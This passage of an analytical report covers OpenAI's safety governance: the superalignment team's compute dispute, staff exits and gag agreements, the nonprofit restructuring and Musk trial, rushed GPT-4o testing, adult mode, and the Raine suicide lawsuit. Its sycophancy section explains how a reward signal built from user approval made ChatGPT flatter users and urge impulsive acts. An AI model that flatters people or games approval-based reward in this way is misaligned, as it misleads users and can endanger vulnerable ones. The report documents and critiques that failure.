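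These accounts agree, but they come largely from people who sympathised with the team, and they don't prove that OpenAI broke its literal promise. An allocation of 1 or 2% in the first year would fit the last row of the table. A team of about 25 people might also have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips, and every other research group presumably wanted more of them. Still, if the leadership was planning to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the team. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

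Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. These accounts don't show that executives were punishing the team for what Sutskever had done, but a research team that depends on one senior ally for its budget is vulnerable if he falls out with the chief executive.

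The refusals left the team with nothing to appeal against. If the leadership had ruled that research on superintelligence was a waste of chips, the team could have challenged that judgement before the board or in public. But a rejected budget request implies only that something else was more urgent that quarter, so the executives could refuse the team without debating safety at all.

### Leike's resignation

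Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, the same week Sutskever left, and explained it in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also complained more broadly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society, and he doubted it was on course to do so.

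Altman and Brockman replied the next day. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They also denied that OpenAI was rushing its products and said it was "ok" if meeting the company's safety bar delayed a release, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Kahn read their reply as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on future models to testing the ones under development. That strategy is defensible, since people learn a lot from existing systems, but it is not the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier. The published parts of the reply do not address the complaint about compute.

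OpenAI told the remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in moving the researchers into the main research division instead of keeping them isolated, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence over it. But they also lose their separate budget, which makes it harder to notice when their share of compute falls.

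Other safety staff left too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had already dismissed one member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April. Press reports at the time attributed this to an alleged leak of information.

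Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He blamed his dismissal on a memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient". He had sent the memo to some of the directors after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason.

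OpenAI denied this, saying that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security.

Saunders later testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This makes it more likely that Aschenbrenner was right about security, but it doesn't show why he lost his job. Sharing an internal document can be both a real breach of confidentiality and a convenient reason to remove a critic, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which led to his dismissal.

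### The exit agreements

OpenAI could also make it expensive for employees to talk about such disputes after they left. Employees earned part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", over time. According to Kahn, departing staff had to sign an agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. People at the company had also told employees that they would lose this equity if they refused to sign.

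The ban on mentioning the clause was perhaps the worst part, because outsiders who heard no criticism from former employees could not know that those employees had signed away the right to criticize OpenAI.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, left in 2024 because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), the restriction was for life and he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. Their article, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, is an opinion piece in favour of stronger legal protection.

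The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May, the day Leike resigned. Altman soon responded on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already correcting its exit paperwork, and that worried former employees could come to him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, but his signature makes it harder to excuse his not knowing about the provision.

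Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. Altman later said that in May the company had removed the equity clause and the requirement to stay silent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

No one has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, but it was large enough to deter people anyway. Some of the people who told Kahn about the missing compute would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their equity. The exit terms had therefore helped to hide the dispute over compute from the public.

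### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Saunders and Kokotajlo both signed. They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell governments, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not fix this. Staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were legal. (California's SB 53 has since closed part of this gap, and members of Congress have proposed other laws.)

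The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would neither make nor enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and would not retaliate by interfering with vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff voice concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

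The last principle is the most contentious, since a company has legitimate secrets and an employee can be wrong about a risk. The signatories accepted that staff should first try a proper anonymous process, once one existed, and should never disclose more than necessary. They did not ask for a vote on releases or a share of compute, so a company could have accepted all four principles and continued to overrule its safety staff.

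On 1 July, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US investment markets. Their letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed (as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported). An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency's staff. According to Legal Dive, the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the law because their non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to regulators, employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government, and employees had to give up any reward for whistleblowing. The lawyers asked the SEC to investigate and to require OpenAI to tell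 everyone who had signed the old agreements about their rights.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC can still penalise a company for the wording of an agreement alone, even if the company never enforced it or has since corrected it.

No SEC penalty or order against OpenAI over these agreements has become public. An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency would not confirm or deny that a complaint existed, so it may have investigated and quietly closed the matter, or it may have done nothing. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican who had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, asked Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how often employees had asked the company for permission to speak to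 federal authorities.

OpenAI might have faced penalties like those in similar cases. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million and Monolith Resources, a much smaller company, $225,000. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over 148 agreements that made former staff waive whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). A fine at that rate, $1,000 per agreement, would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. Required notices to former staff might have mattered more, but OpenAI had begun sending its own before the whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to Gensler. The SEC rule also doesn't cover how a company allocates its chips.

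### Why publicity changed one and not the other

OpenAI's exit terms and the shortfall in the compute promised to its safety team became public in the same week of May. By 23 May, Fortune (2024) had listed both among Altman's public relations problems. Two months later, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked him about both in one letter. The answers on the two issues were very different.

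Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against former employees unless the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Employees of a private company often have to wait for a company-approved sale to turn their equity into cash, and the senators also asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from such sales. Kwon was less direct on this request. He repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address access to the sales.

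Kwon said that OpenAI was still upholding the compute pledge, and that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote the same on 1 August, describing a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by Dataconomy (2024). The 2023 announcement supports them in saying that other teams would share the compute, but it does not extend the pledge to all safety work. If OpenAI can count routine testing of ChatGPT towards the 20%, it could meet the target without giving any more chips to the research it had promised to fund. Neither restatement included a figure for the compute OpenAI had delivered.

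By its own account, OpenAI had never used the exit terms, so it lost little by giving them up, and keeping them would have angered staff who might one day leave. Journalists also had the documents, so OpenAI could not plausibly dispute their contents. The promised compute was expensive, and product teams wanted the same chips. Outsiders could not count the chips, and OpenAI had never defined the 20% precisely enough for anyone to prove that it had fallen short. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so the company can still say that it is keeping its promise.

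## The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit control before attorneys general and a jury

OpenAI's directors were able to fire Altman in 2023 because the nonprofit they ran controlled the business. Within a year the company was planning to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI over the plan. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and was already suing it, asked a federal court to undo its turn towards profit.

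The disputes before the attorneys general and the jury were both about whether OpenAI's for-profit arm could become independent of the nonprofit's board, which has a legal duty to the mission. That board is the only body inside OpenAI that can overrule the chief executive on a contested release. If the for-profit arm became independent, the nonprofit could no longer overrule or replace that arm's directors.

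OpenAI mainly argued that it had to restructure because it needed money. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The need for money is a good reason to have investors, but a weaker reason to remove the nonprofit's control. OpenAI eventually restructured with the nonprofit still formally in charge, and in March 2026 it raised $122 billion.

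### The states' power over a charity

In 2015 OpenAI incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. That responsibility covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there.

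Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

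Other groups could only ask the two officials to act. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI said in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

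In 2025, OpenAI gave up its first plan and instead proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would control. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta for the change. Her account is plausible because either official could have asked a court to block the deal, but she was also an elected politician describing her own success.

Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to the new plan, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. OpenAI also removed the cap on how much its investors could earn.

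### The safety conditions

In exchange, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the safety-related ones, and Delaware's announcement contains similar terms. The table shows how each would work and whether anyone is known to have used it by September 2026.

| Condition | How it would be enforced | Known use |
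|---|---|---|
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it | The SSC invokes a contract between the nonprofit and the company | Two formal requests for a delay, at unknown dates |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The company's charter contains the rule, and the nonprofit can remove directors | None known |
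| The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers | The states can check the list of directors | Kolter holds the post |
| At least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | The states can check the list of directors | OpenAI had named nobody |
| California hears in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority | The state can object and go to court | None known |
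| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in control, in the company's mission or in its own special shares | The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, then go to court | None known |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The nonprofit's board has the last word if the two disagree | No sign of dedicated staff for safety oversight |
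| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff meet California's officials quarterly | The public can see whether a report appears | No report yet; the meetings are private |

OpenAI also promised California that it would keep reducing risks to teenagers, but the memorandum sets no standard for how much it must do.

The memorandum doesn't provide for fines. If OpenAI breaks a condition, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Both attorneys general made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Not For Private Gain's September review listed no enforcement action by either state. (California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI comes up later, with the break-in at Hugging Face.)

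A breach of the rule that directors may consider only the mission would be hard to prove, because it depends on what the directors had in mind. A director who wants to release a model can say he thinks it is safe. The rule may be more useful as protection for cautious directors. If stockholders sued over money they lost to a delay, the directors could point out that the company's charter forbade them to consider that loss.

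The limit on shared directors is much easier to check. In September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but it put them on both boards. Their companies are OpenAI customers. The deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit was in late October.

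OpenAI must notify California before the nonprofit gives up control of the company, but not before the chief executive releases a model that his safety staff oppose. The attorney general can ask about such a dispute at a quarterly meeting, but only if he knows about it.

### What the safety committee's power rests on

The nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt models. The attorneys general did not create this power to stop a release, but California obtained a promise that the restructuring would not remove it.

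The memorandum also required a contract between the nonprofit and the new company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" over the company's actions on safety and security. The scope of that right therefore depends partly on the committee's earlier practice, which outsiders don't know. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta but has not published it or explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".

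It is unclear whether the nonprofit's board could later weaken the committee. The words "will continue to have" suggest that it could not, but the same paragraph requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that they are possible. California could argue that removing the power to halt a release would break the agreement, and OpenAI could reply that it only had to give notice. This matters because nearly all the directors who could change the committee's powers also sit on the company's board.

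If the committee halted a release and the chief executive refused to comply, the nonprofit could enforce its contract or replace the company's directors, and California could go to the court in San Francisco. The judge would then have to rule on whether the committee had the authority to halt the release, but could let the committee decide how dangerous the model was. But if the committee chose not to act, the memorandum would not give the attorney general the power to order a halt himself.

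No such confrontation has become public. Kolter did not say whether his committee's two requests for a delay came before or after the restructuring. Nobody resisted those requests, so they don't show whether the committee would prevail if the leadership refused one.

Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony weakens that argument somewhat. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

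The nonprofit may not see oversight as its main job. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, so his description is accurate in that context, but it omits the nonprofit's power to halt a release the company wants to make.

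### Musk's claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in March 2024 and moved the case to federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). By November 2024 his complaint contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, and the judge let two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman go forward (Fortune, 2026).

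The first claim was breach of charitable trust. Attorneys general normally bring such claims, so Musk argued that his dealings with the founders had created a trust that tied his donations to a charitable aim. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions. His other claim was unjust enrichment, that Altman and Brockman had wrongly profited as OpenAI became a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

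Musk asked for $150 billion for a charitable trust, not for himself, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. To do so, a federal judge would have had to undo an arrangement that two attorneys general had accepted months earlier.

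Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases and gave the jury only an advisory role, keeping the final decision for herself, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She told the lawyers, as Wang reported, that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Even a complete victory for Musk would therefore have changed who ran OpenAI without deciding whether any of its models was safe.

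### A verdict about dates

The jury heard 11 days of evidence and began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026. In the meantime, the judge started the remedies phase. Musk's first witness in that phase was the damages expert C. Paul Wazzan, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. According to Schrager, who covered the trial for the Daily Journal, Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jury had reached a verdict.

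After deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk knew enough to sue long before he did, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

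Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether Microsoft had played a part in the alleged breach. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and safety was never part of the case.

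Time limits on lawsuits don't fit this kind of complaint well. A charity can drift from its purpose over many years, and a donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little harm to show. If he waits for stronger evidence, he may miss the deadline. But the limits also protect defendants from having to explain old conversations after memories have faded, and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

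Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities". He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. The press reported his promise to appeal but not a filed notice. An appeal that made headlines that summer was in a different case, in which his company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

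### A competitor as plaintiff

OpenAI argued that Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, was suing to damage a competitor. It also said that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). In early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, but the other founders refused.

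In February 2025, six months after Musk sued in federal court, a group of investors led by xAI offered to buy the nonprofit. That offer is harder to reconcile with his case. Taylor testified that a takeover by for-profit investors "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW.

These facts are a good reason to doubt that Musk sued mainly to protect a charity. The money he asked for would have gone to a trust, but xAI would have benefited if a court had removed OpenAI's leaders and unwound its structure. OpenAI argued that his attempts to hire its staff for a rival should count against him under the "unclean hands" doctrine, which lets a court refuse relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly. The jury did not need to decide that defense either, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

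Musk's motives are not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises. Very few people could have brought this case. The plaintiff needed an early donation large enough to support a claim, and enough money to fight OpenAI and Microsoft for two years. Musk met both requirements, but he also ran a competing company. The attorneys general had no stake in a rival and didn't need to have donated.

### What each effort achieved

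Delaware's review took just over a year, and Bonta said his took about a year and a half. Musk's suit took 26 months from its first filing to the verdict. By then OpenAI had completed the restructuring, so Musk's lawyers had to ask the judge to reverse it. The attorneys general could negotiate the terms before the restructuring because OpenAI wanted to know that they would not sue.

The attorneys general achieved much more than Musk's lawsuit did. They kept the nonprofit in control and restricted what directors may consider when they decide on safety, though they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its duties. The lawsuit did not change who makes decisions at OpenAI. It may have helped the states by keeping up pressure during the negotiations, but there is no direct evidence of this.

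The public learned far more from the lawsuit than from the states' negotiations, which were private. Neither the SSC's contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines its authority is public. The trial brought out hundreds of pieces of evidence, including Brockman's private journal and the executives' text messages, along with testimony about November 2023. Kolter's account of the two requested delays is the main public evidence that the SSC has ever used its power over releases, and he gave it only because Musk had sued.

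### The planned share offering

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public made the outcome of the trial much more important to the company. Investors would hesitate to buy into a business that a judge might unwind, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described the verdict as clearing a major obstacle to the offering. Microsoft was both a defendant and one of the largest shareholders. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was also preparing its own public offering, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

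The attorneys general also had economic interests. In its memorandum, California credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefit to the state, and expects more tax revenue. The memorandum's first condition is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. It is proper for a state to want to keep a large employer, but that interest gave Bonta a reason not to push the company too far. A successful share offering would probably also bring California substantial tax revenue.

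New investors could also put pressure on the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract will survive the offering. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, and California would have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

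## ChatGPT releases that staff or advisers questioned, and the lawsuits over harm

OpenAI's board is not publicly known to have taken part in three disputed decisions about ChatGPT: the launch of the GPT-4o model in May 2024, an update to it in April 2025, and a plan to allow erotic conversations. In each case staff or advisers had doubts beforehand, and the company's leaders or managers decided what to do about them. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have since sued, and so have the attorneys general of nine states. Some of these plaintiffs rely on what is known about how OpenAI tested its models.

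### The week of tests before GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the original Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, despite employees' complaints. OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

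A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and made a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new results were alarming. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

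The fallback plan is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. It let the leadership accept a bad test result and still launch on time, and results from an earlier version are useful evidence about a later one if the scores are far below the danger threshold. But the plan worked only if the SAG had time to notice a bad result. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, but objected that the leadership had treated the tests as an afterthought. OpenAI said at launch that the model scored no higher than Medium in any risk category, which meant its rules allowed the release. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed that rating.

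Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future, but the disputed Financial Times report of April 2025 suggests that it shortened testing instead. In 2026, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that this had made safety work harder to coordinate.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually frank account of how the company had decided to release the update.

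The flattery came from the way OpenAI trained the model. In training, the model writes responses, and OpenAI rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believed that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

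Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

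OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a ChatGPT update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving more weight to the automated tests and A/B results than to the testers' impressions.

The testers had only a vague feeling to set against the numbers that favored the update. Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to test it. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in such a test whether or not it is good for them. The testers' unease was some of the only evidence that did not depend on what users enjoyed in the moment. OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision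 or say how many testers had doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No court or regulator was involved. The reversal was quick, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback.

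OpenAI also committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. These rules would have given the testers a stronger case in April, but not a veto, since someone at OpenAI still has to decide when testers' unease is serious enough to stop a launch.

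### Adult mode and the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology. Their role was "to advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

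The council reportedly warned unanimously against the feature. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access to the feature. One member, citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company's age check at one point mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults.

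Altman argued that adults should decide for themselves. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. OpenAI also planned to launch the feature with text only, without erotic images, voice or video. Both are reasonable points about adults, but neither resolves the objection about minors, which depends on how well the age check works. Altman also had a commercial reason, since he had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal.

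Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan for ChatGPT's "adult mode". OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised (Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*). She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

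The timing fits retaliation, but it would look the same if a colleague had made a genuine complaint. The evidence behind the allegation is not public. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions. (The law on retaliation comes up later, with the three researchers OpenAI fired.)

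In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* gave more weight to the advisers' opposition. Because OpenAI gave several reasons, it is impossible to say how much of the delay was due to the advisers, and the company still decides whether to launch the feature.

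### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say the chatbot became their son's confidant and therapist. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations because it already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

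Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the Raines don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and then the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. To prove negligence, the Raines would have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have tested more, designed the chatbot differently or given better warnings.

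Internal safety disputes can be evidence for both claims. If a tester warned that lonely users were becoming dependent on the chatbot, the warning would help prove that OpenAI knew of the risk. A rejected proposal to end conversations about suicide would suggest that a safer design was available. If an executive knowingly overruled such a warning, the family could ask for punitive damages, which California allows when a company consciously disregards people's safety. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), plaintiffs in these cases therefore want OpenAI's safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

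The Raines allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by one day, leaving a week for tests that should have taken months. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that represents other plaintiffs, also cites rushed testing in a wrongful-death complaint. The schedule shows haste, but its connection to the deaths is weak because the tests that week covered risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Another month of them would probably have revealed little about how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager.

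OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is more relevant, because the company admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no launch test for it. The update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, which happened two weeks earlier, but the admission could help show what OpenAI knew about the versions he did use. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam died. Internal documents supporting that claim would be much stronger evidence than the launch schedule.

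### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It said Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and prohibit bypassing safeguards. It also said that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could see those referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, but also as evidence that the system had repeatedly detected signs of danger and the conversations had continued.

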